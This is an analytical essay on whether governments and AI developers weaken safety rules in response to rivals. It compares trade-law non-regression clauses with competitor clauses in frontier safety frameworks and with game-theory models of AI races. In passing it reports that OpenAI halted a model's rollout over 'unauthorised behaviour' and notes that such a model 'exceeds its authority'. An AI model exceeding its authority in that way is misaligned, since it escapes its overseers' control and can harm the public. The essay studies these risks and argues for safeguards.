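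The Omnibus also contains a narrow no-reduction rule. The Commission may lift some of the AI Act's requirements for products already covered by similar rules, but only if those rules protect people at least as well and the change "does not reduce the overall level of protection". This is stricter than a trade clause because it applies regardless of the Commission's motive or the effect on trade. But it limits only the Commission's use of this power, so Parliament and the member states can still weaken the Act by passing another law.

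### Are governments deregulating AI against each other?

Abiri argues that governments are treating AI safety roughly as the two countries in the waste-water example treated their rivers. Abiri says many policymakers now believe they must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of a rival power, and calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". US Vice President J.D. Vance warned a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. OpenAI and Google cited international competition when the US government asked for advice on AI policy that year.

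The belief depends on three assumptions, and Abiri rejects all of them:

- Deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow companies down. Abiri replies that clear rules often help by reducing uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
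- A lead gained this way makes the country safer. Abiri replies that it spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation now, may later help small groups make biological weapons, and could end with systems that nobody controls.

The figures on the American lead are from early 2025. They show that rivals caught up, but they do not show that a lead of a few months is worthless. A government that expects AI to speed up AI development might think even a short lead could grow. The evidence from environmental law is also indirect, because a filter on a furnace does not delay a product's release the way a long safety test might.

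If Abiri is right that deregulating AI brings no real advantage, each country would do better to keep its rules even if its rival dropped them, whereas in the waste-water example each country gained by cutting its rule whatever the other did. Governments would then need better information more than they needed a treaty. But a government convinced that safety rules will make it lose the race is unlikely to give up its right to cut them by treaty, even if that belief is mistaken.

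The Omnibus is weak evidence that such a race is under way. Its supporters talked about competitiveness, but the standards really were late, and the EU left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) thought it an overstatement to say the Commission's original proposals showed that American deregulation was setting Europe's direction. It also reported that the Commission would review how all its digital rules affect competitiveness and where they needed further changes. The evidence for a race will be stronger if the EU later cuts the duties on general-purpose models and cites looser American rules as a reason.

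### The case for rules that are easy to loosen

Some critics think the EU has loosened its AI rules too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes that gave the EU more time. If so, a non-regression clause would protect rules that are too strict.

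Legislators are especially likely to make mistakes with a technology that changes this fast. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the chapter on general-purpose models came later, during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A non-regression clause would not prevent such additions, but it could make a government hesitate to remove a duty that proved useless, for fear that a trading partner would call the removal a regression.

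The change to the rules on bias shows how hard it can be to tell whether a law has been weakened. A company may now use data on job applicants' ethnicity to check whether its hiring software discriminates, even if it did not build the software. This loosens a privacy rule, but it may protect more people from discrimination. A panel of trade experts would be poorly placed to decide which effect was greater.

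The trade link would leave a government some room to remove a rule that did not work. It would leave less room with AI rules than with rules on most other subjects, because governments so often discuss AI policy in terms of competitiveness.

### Countries with nothing to regress from

A country with no AI law has none to weaken, so if it and the EU promised each other not to weaken their AI laws, only the EU would give anything up. The United States would have almost no model safety law to weaken if the clause used the USMCA's definition, which leaves out California's law.

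Suppose, in the waste-water example, that A has the rule and B never did. A gets 3 points a year and B gets 13. Without a treaty, A could drop its rule, and both would get 6. With a non-regression clause, A has to stay at 3 while B keeps its 13 without breaking any promise. A would be foolish to sign unless B first adopted the rule.

A moving baseline like CETA's could also discourage countries from passing a first AI law. A government unsure how to regulate AI may prefer voluntary guidelines, which it can withdraw freely. A fixed baseline like the EU–UK agreement's would avoid this, but would not protect a first AI law passed after the starting date.

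Governments could fill the gap by first agreeing on minimum rules and then promising not to weaken their own laws. The labour chapters of EU trade agreements similarly combine a non-regression clause with international labour conventions. But AI has no comparably detailed set of conventions, so the parties would have to negotiate the content of the rules, which a non-regression clause normally lets them avoid.

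They could instead copy the EU–UK agreement's rebalancing measures, which apply even if neither side has weakened its laws. A country with strict AI rules could then respond to a partner that had none. Proving the effect on trade would be just as hard, and so would choosing a response. A model that customers use over the internet doesn't pass through customs, so a tariff would probably have to fall on unrelated goods, which an arbitrator might not accept as strictly necessary.

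## Do AI developers weaken safeguards because of their rivals?

Countries could promise each other not to weaken AI law, but developers choose many of their safeguards themselves. They describe these safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, published policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A company can rewrite its framework without parliamentary approval. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's duties depend on what rival developers do. These clauses are unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, since governments seldom write into a law that they will weaken it if a neighbour weakens its own.

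### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI included a competitor clause in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a "High" level of capability, for example if it could help people with only basic training to make known biological weapons. Under the clause, OpenAI may lower those requirements if another developer releases a system at that level or above without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

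1. It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
2. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Under the USMCA or the EU's trade agreements, a link to competition is part of what makes weakening protections a breach. OpenAI's clause instead allows it to weaken safeguards because of a rival's conduct, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

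Suppose two developers with this clause protect their models at level 10 on an invented scale, and a third releases a similar model at level 4. Both may then drop to 5. If a newcomer releases a model at level 2, both may drop to 3. The fourth condition requires them to protect their models better than the most careless developer does, so how far they can drop depends on that developer.

The second condition should limit the fall, but it leaves room for argument. If the careless release has already raised the chance of a disaster to 5% a year, a developer that adds 0.2 percentage points may reasonably call its contribution small. If four others do the same, the five together add a full percentage point.

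Two other frameworks from early 2025 depend less directly on what rivals do. Google DeepMind noted in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* reserved its strictest category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A Meta model could therefore fall outside that category if a rival had already released an equally capable one.

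### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a much firmer promise, which did not depend on what other developers did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

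Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on more than one developer. If one paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

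In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, not all of which concern rivals. Tests had been less decisive than it had hoped: its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Some safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Even a company without competitors would have struggled to meet that standard, though it could have kept its promise by not building the model.

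If Anthropic were a government under a treaty with a purpose test, its policy would be strong evidence against it, because Anthropic attributes the change there to "a collective action problem" among developers. A complainant who had to prove an effect on competition would have a weaker case, because Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared had arisen.

### Which clauses loosen and which tighten

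Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this approach. Its Appendix A describes three scenarios in which Anthropic has greater obligations because of what its competitors do or fail to do. The policy also covers "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

| Clause | What rivals do | What the developer may or must do |
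|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, on the four conditions |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | Their systems help make the industry-wide risk high | May go ahead partly for that reason, if it publishes its analysis |
| Anthropic, in the lead | None will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
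| Anthropic, strong competitors | All that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | One adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

The first two clauses permit a developer to do less because a rival is lax, while the last two require Anthropic to do more because a rival is strict, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Anthropic's duty when it is in the lead applies only while it has no close rival.

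The marginal risk rule mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report. Unlike OpenAI's fourth condition, the rule does not require the company to stay more protective than the rival it cites.

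The duties to delay leave a gap, because a single lax competitor can release Anthropic from both. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and two of the competitors can make a strong argument for safety while the third cannot. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The policy also requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors before a duty begins, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Missing evidence therefore favours the developer, the opposite of what happens under the USMCA's presumption about effects on trade.

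Anthropic has responded to part of this concern. After readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The current policy adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the three scenarios. This is a useful statement of intent, but it is much weaker than a duty to pause.

It is also hard to tell when the duties to delay begin. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as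 a year earlier. METR thought much of this speedup was due to help from AI. The estimate is close to the policy's threshold but does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy covers capabilities in general and compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.

### Did protection actually fall?

The February rewrite withdrew a promise about future models, but Anthropic still undertakes to maintain or improve the protections it activated in May 2025, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The EU could similarly say that delaying its deforestation law removed no protection in force, because the law did not yet apply. Anthropic had left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined, but its old promise still required it to stop if it lacked adequate ones. Removing that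 requirement probably reduced protection, though nobody can measure by how much.

Later revisions are harder to classify. In version 3.0, the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a threat actor, such as an expert-backed team, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. A revision in May 2026 made the threshold harder to reach by requiring that the model be able to stand in for scarce world-leading specialists. It also made the threshold easier to reach, because the weapons now need only be capable of consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said it made the changes to track the threat better.

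In July, Anthropic also narrowed the group of employees who must receive its unredacted risk reports, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200. It cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. A ban that applied only to weakening safeguards because of rivals would probably not cover either change, unless a complainant could show that the stated reasons were false.

### A broken promise or a reserved right?

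In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on, though he credits the company with announcing the change before it broke its word in practice. He also argues that the damage extends beyond Anthropic, because developers and governments will find it harder to trust each other's commitments. In a second post, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

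A personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies that the promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy. It had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so on this account the promise had contained a competitor clause from the start.

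A company does not break a promise by using an exception it published, and anyone who read the policy closely had notice of this one. But the warning concerned rivals that failed to make similar commitments, and Anthropic itself reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The critics also have the better argument about the consequences. If each developer may drop its commitments when it believes that others are not doing enough, each has less reason to expect the others to keep theirs.

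### Decisions to slow down

Developers have also held back models despite competition. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would take up half of a three-month lead.

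Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. The delay is only partial, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Amodei expects this research to recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved.

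These decisions are good evidence that rivalry does not force developers to release every model as soon as they can, but weaker evidence that developers will accept a serious competitive loss. A model that exceeds its authority could be bad for business as well as dangerous, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to hold it back. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of its announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much harm, though other news may have moved the price. Amodei also thinks that voluntary steps are not enough and that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

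### Why a developer that fears catastrophe might still race

Gan (2026) models why developers might go faster than they would collectively choose in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three identical laboratories are developing AI that speeds up AI research. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

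Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces total risk. The delay also costs each laboratory some profit, because money that arrives later is worth less.

Laboratories are unwilling to wait for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large prize. In the main case, a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Second, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, but each laboratory ignores what the other two would lose when it chooses its own speed.

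Gan combines these in a hurdle, the reduction in risk that a month of delay must bring before a laboratory accepts it. With *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, and a sensitivity *κ* of the contest to arrival dates, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. In the main case, *r* is 0.25% a month, *κ* is 7.5% a month and *π* is one half:

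- Discounting alone contributes 0.25 points.
- Ignoring the other laboratories' losses adds 0.5 points.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule that set one pace for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because one of them gets the prize however slowly they all move. If a month's delay reduced the accumulated risk by 3%, all three would accept the delay under a common rule, but each would refuse it when choosing alone.

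| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

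The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that laboratories in the model would race at that speed. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on those assumptions.

How much the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after laboratories take full account of the risk their own research creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%.

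If the probability of the danger is below about 12%, no level of competition would make laboratories choose the speed the model assumes. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Because the model assumes a full-speed race and the surveys do not, these estimates are not directly comparable with the 12% threshold, but readers who think the danger is low have little reason to rely on the model's figures. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race and assumes the danger ends once the most advanced AI arrives.

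### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan also tests what happens if one laboratory adopts the slow pace of the common rule and the others respond as they like. The other two reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. By Gan's formula, they would then finish in about 20 months, only two months later than before. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Milder restraint achieves a similar share of the improvement. If one laboratory cuts its research to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

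This supports one part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause, that one developer's pause would do far less than an industry-wide one. But Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and in each case Gan reports, one laboratory's restraint makes the world safer. Gan's model cannot fully test Anthropic's claim, because it assumes that the three laboratories are equally dangerous and that none shares its safety research with the others. If the most careful laboratory dropped out, the benefit would be smaller, and the loss of its safety research might outweigh that benefit. If the prize were smaller, slight restraint by one laboratory would also make its rivals speed up a little.

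The model is mainly about speed and holds safety effort fixed. When Gan instead makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the laboratories race faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. A developer could therefore keep every safeguard and still take part in a dangerous race. For this reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

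### When restraint can last

Gan assumes that each laboratory chooses one pace and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. They assume that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm's models get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

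The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit from it. Take a case in which safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Advances by both firms together raise each one's profits at a rate of 1, while a firm's own advances, with its rival's held constant, raise them at a rate of 2. Racing adds half a unit of capability per unit of time, so it is worth an extra 0.5 in profit growth if both race, and 1 to a firm deciding whether to keep up with a rival that is racing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, an average rate of disaster during a race, and compare it with these two figures:

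| Effective hazard in this example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing, because either firm would gain by leaving an agreement to pace |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, since racing is too dangerous even against a rival that always races |

If safety improved at 90% of top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because developers give up less growth by pacing themselves.

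In the middle range, unlike in the waste-water example, each firm prefers to pace if the other does, but neither can get the other to pace by slowing down alone. In one numerical case, a slight leader that temporarily slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep the firms racing.

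Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety improves at half the top speed of development and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. At low danger, the firms cannot sustain pacing even with a very short delay, and at high danger they can sustain it with any delay. In the middle range, provided the danger never gets too high, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, could help by revealing internal progress earlier.

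This is more hopeful than Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The conclusions differ mainly because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that speeds up, while firms in Gan's cannot react once they have chosen. Real developers can react, but there are more than two of them, and they see each other's internal AI models late and imperfectly. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate which range the industry is in, so their model shows what restraint would require but does not predict whether it will happen.

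### An experiment with 338 players

Both models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple race, analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

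A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, or their prediction that risk-averse players would choose Unsafe less often.

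The rules may partly explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 in total. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing that total, so the expected earnings are about 99. Getting slightly ahead was therefore very attractive at every level of risk.

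The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant in an otherwise similar analysis that ignored first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

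The experiment also could not test whether competition itself makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group developing the technology without a rival. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm many others. Ordinary people playing for small sums may also behave differently from executives who answer to boards, consult lawyers and have billions of dollars at stake. The finding about imitation is still plausible, and it fits OpenAI's clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's lower ones.

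### How close is the resemblance to a race between states?

Countries and AI developers have a similar incentive to cut protection, but it is stronger for developers because part of the harm falls on others. In the waste-water example, a country that drops its rule suffers all 4 points of damage itself. If half of that damage instead flows downstream to its neighbour, Country A gets 15 points by dropping the rule alone, because it bears only 2 points of damage and still attracts factories worth 7. Its gain from dropping the rule rises from 3 points to 5, but if both countries drop it, each still ends up with 6. An AI developer is in a similar position if its product could harm its rivals and the public.

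A large enough shared danger can make competing developers more cautious, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because no company profits from winning a race that ends in disaster. Polluted rivers rarely threaten a government's survival, so states have no comparable reason to avoid weakening environmental laws. Whether AI developers have such a reason depends on how great they think the danger is, and they disagree about that.

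The evidence of motive is much stronger for AI developers than for governments. Economists had to infer a race between governments from statistics, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have written that a rival's conduct can change what they require of themselves. But their documents describe what they may do in future, and neither Anthropic's rewrite nor the later revisions show a company removing a working safeguard to keep up with a rival. For governments, Davies and Vadlamannati could at least measure worsening labour practices.

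Developers are also harder to watch than governments. A parliament must repeal a law publicly, even if inspectors can quietly stop visiting factories. A developer can shorten its safety tests or speed up its research without publishing anything, and its rivals may wrongly suspect it of doing so. Under a clause that lets companies respond to each other's laxity, such a mistake could start the race. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously guards against this only if a company can find out what is happening inside a competitor.

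## Would a ban on competitive weakening work for AI developers?

A ban on competitive weakening would prohibit AI developers from weakening their safeguards when the purpose or effect is to gain a competitive advantage. OpenAI's competitor clause does the opposite by letting the company loosen its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. No law or agreement appears to impose such a ban on AI developers yet.

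### Which parts of a trade clause carry over

In a trade agreement, governments make the promises, not the companies that profit from weaker rules. An AI developer would be both a party to the agreement and a competitor. It would have more reason than a government to break its promise, since much of the harm would fall on others. It would also gain less by making the promise. Countries accept non-regression clauses as part of a deal that opens foreign markets to their exporters, but a developer can already sell in most markets without such a promise, so somebody would have to offer it something in return.

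The baseline looks easier to establish for an AI developer than for a country, because a country's environmental law is spread across many statutes and regulations, whereas a developer's framework is usually one document with a version number and a date. But many safeguards are not in that document. If a developer normally tests for eight weeks and its framework requires only "thorough" testing, it can halve the time without changing the document. A ban would also have to cover such practices, and someone would have to record them.

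The same AI safeguard can protect people less as models become more capable. This problem is rare with trade clauses, since a limit on waste water protects a river about as well in 2030 as in 2026. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. The answer that gets through is harmless if the model knows little biology, but dangerous if a later model could guide an amateur through the whole process. A non-regression clause would not apply, because the developer has not weakened the filter. Only rules that become stricter as models improve can deal with this. A ban could not create such rules, but it could stop developers from removing the ones already in frontier safety frameworks.

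Developers can weaken protection in the same three ways as governments. They can rewrite the framework, exempt one model from it, or leave it unchanged and stop following it.

The link to competition does not carry over to AI developers. A government may cut a rule to save public money or to get older people hired, and a trade clause can separate those reasons from commercial ones. A company has mostly commercial reasons for what it does. Shorter tests, for example, bring revenue forward whatever prompted the change. A ban on every weakening that helped a developer compete would therefore cover nearly all of them. Developers could avoid a narrower ban, on changes made in response to a rival, by not mentioning rivals.

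CETA gives governments few exceptions and relies on the trade link to permit reasonable changes. A ban on competitive weakening by AI developers could not rely on the link for this, so it would need exceptions, such as one for dropping tests that turn out to measure nothing useful.

### Eight weeks of testing cut to four

Suppose a developer, Alder, promises in its framework to run eight weeks of safety testing before each release. Its rival Birch launches a strong model on 1 March. On 15 March, Alder publishes a revised framework that cuts the testing period to four weeks. Outside evaluators agree that the shorter tests find fewer dangerous behaviours, so protection has fallen. Whether Alder has broken a ban depends on how the link to competition is worded in the ban.

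Under a rule modelled on the *Mangold* case, Alder would lose if it justified the cut by saying it had to keep up with Birch's launch, but it could make the same cut for another reason. For example, it would probably win if it said that automated tools now do most of the work and produced a study it commissioned in January. Germany defended its age limit with similar evidence. The study would not have to be right, as long as Alder really acted on it.

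Under the test from the Guatemala case, Birch would have to prove that the cut gave Alder some competitive advantage. The two companies clearly compete, and Alder reached customers four weeks sooner. Suppose customers signed contracts with Alder worth $200 million a year in those weeks. Some of them would have waited for Alder anyway, while others would have gone to Birch. Alder's sales records might show which, but the Guatemala panel could not order anyone to hand over documents, so under the same procedure Birch would have to guess. The arbitrators might still infer an advantage, as the panel did when a clothing company dismissed a whole union committee. A four-week head start would support that inference fairly well if a new model leads the market for only a few months.

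Under the USMCA's presumption, Birch would only have to show that Alder sells models in competition with others. Alder's reasons and sales records would matter little, because a company cannot rebut the presumption by showing that it gained nothing.

A rule modelled on rebalancing in the EU–UK agreement would compare Alder's four weeks with Birch's own testing, whether or not Alder had broken a promise. If Birch tests for eight weeks and loses substantial business as a result, it may take a proportionate measure. If Birch also tests for four weeks, it has no claim, even though Alder has halved its testing.

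Small changes to the facts separate the four rules:

| Facts | Stated reason | Proven effect | Presumed effect | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder cites Birch's launch and wins customers by releasing early; Birch tests for eight weeks | Breach | Breach if Birch can prove the advantage | Breach | Birch may respond |
| The same, but Alder cites better tools and has an earlier study | No breach | Breach if Birch can prove the advantage | Breach | Birch may respond |
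| Alder cites Birch's launch, but a chip shortage holds its release to the original date | Breach | Probably no breach | Breach | No response |
| Alder cites Birch's launch and wins customers, but Birch tests for only four weeks | Breach | Breach if Birch can prove the advantage | Breach | No response |
| Alder has always tested for four weeks and Birch for eight, and Birch loses customers | No breach | No breach | No breach | Birch may respond |

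The stated-reason rule penalises companies for being open about their motives. Anthropic openly attributed part of its February 2026 rewrite to its competitors, and under this rule it would have done better to give only its other reasons. The proven-effect rule depends on evidence that the accused company holds. The presumption avoids both problems, but it covers almost every cut to safeguards by a company with competitors, so in practice it bans weakening them in general. That may be the better rule for safeguards against catastrophe, since the public is in the same danger whatever the developer's motive. But the exceptions, rather than the link to competition, would then have to separate good changes from bad ones.

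### What could take the place of a tariff

When the EU puts a tariff on British bottles because British furnaces run without filters, the tariff offsets some of the British producers' cost advantage, and European furnaces keep their filters. The injured side may impose a tariff in response, but may not weaken its own pollution law.

A competitor clause gives a developer that licence. It works like B's threat in the waste-water example to drop its own rule if A did. The threat might deter A, but carrying it out produces the result the treaty was meant to prevent. The threat is even worse when the danger is a catastrophe that could affect everyone. If Birch answers Alder's shorter tests by cutting its own, the public faces two poorly tested models, and Alder loses only part of its head start.

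If careful developers could not respond at all, the least careful might set the pace, as Anthropic fears. But careful developers could respond without weakening their safeguards. Birch cannot tax Alder's products, so someone else would have to impose the penalty.

Buyers could penalize shortened testing through their contracts. A bank that pays for Alder's model could require the full eight weeks of tests and reserve the right to leave or get a refund if Alder shortens them. Alder could then lose the sales that the cut was meant to win, and some of that business would go to Birch. Nobody would have to prove Alder's motive. But a buyer mainly protects itself, and many would be glad to have the new model four weeks sooner, just as foreign exporters welcomed the delay to the EU's deforestation law.

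A government has more reason to care about people outside the contract. It could buy only from developers that kept their safeguards, which would also give developers something in return for their promise. This works best before the government depends on a particular supplier. A ministry that uses Alder's model in thousands of offices will hesitate to stop using it over four weeks of testing.

Chip makers and cloud companies could withhold computing power from a developer that breached the clause. That penalty would be severe, possibly far out of proportion to the advantage the developer gained. The suppliers are also not neutral. Nvidia profits when developers expand, and Google rents out computing power to companies whose models compete with its own.

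A regulator could match a fine more closely to the gain. If four extra weeks of sales bring Alder $80 million in profit, and the regulator detects half of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $160 million to deter the company. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million. But neither law makes it an offence in itself to loosen a framework.

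A delay may be the closest equivalent to a rebalancing tariff. If Alder had gained a four-week head start, a regulator could cancel it by making Alder hold back its next release by four weeks. No one would have to estimate Alder's profits or weaken a safeguard. Alder would keep the customers it had already won, so the delay might have to be somewhat longer than the head start. The regulator would also need the power to delay releases, which no voluntary agreement can give it.

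### Leaving the ban to each company's policy

A developer could ban competitive weakening by adding a sentence to its framework, and delete the sentence a month later. It could make deletion harder by requiring a board vote or a waiting period, but it usually controls those rules too.

Consumer law might give public promises some force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish developers that break them. That would help against a company that secretly broke its promise, but less against one that openly withdrew it first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

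Some rules already cover changes to frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which as amended applies from January 2027, has much the same requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office access to the updated version within five business days.

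All three require disclosure, but none forbids a change just because it loosens protection. Alder could cut its tests to four weeks and still satisfy SB 53's rule on changes by publishing a justification that cites Birch's launch. The law penalises a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but Alder could avoid that penalty by changing the framework before shortening any tests.

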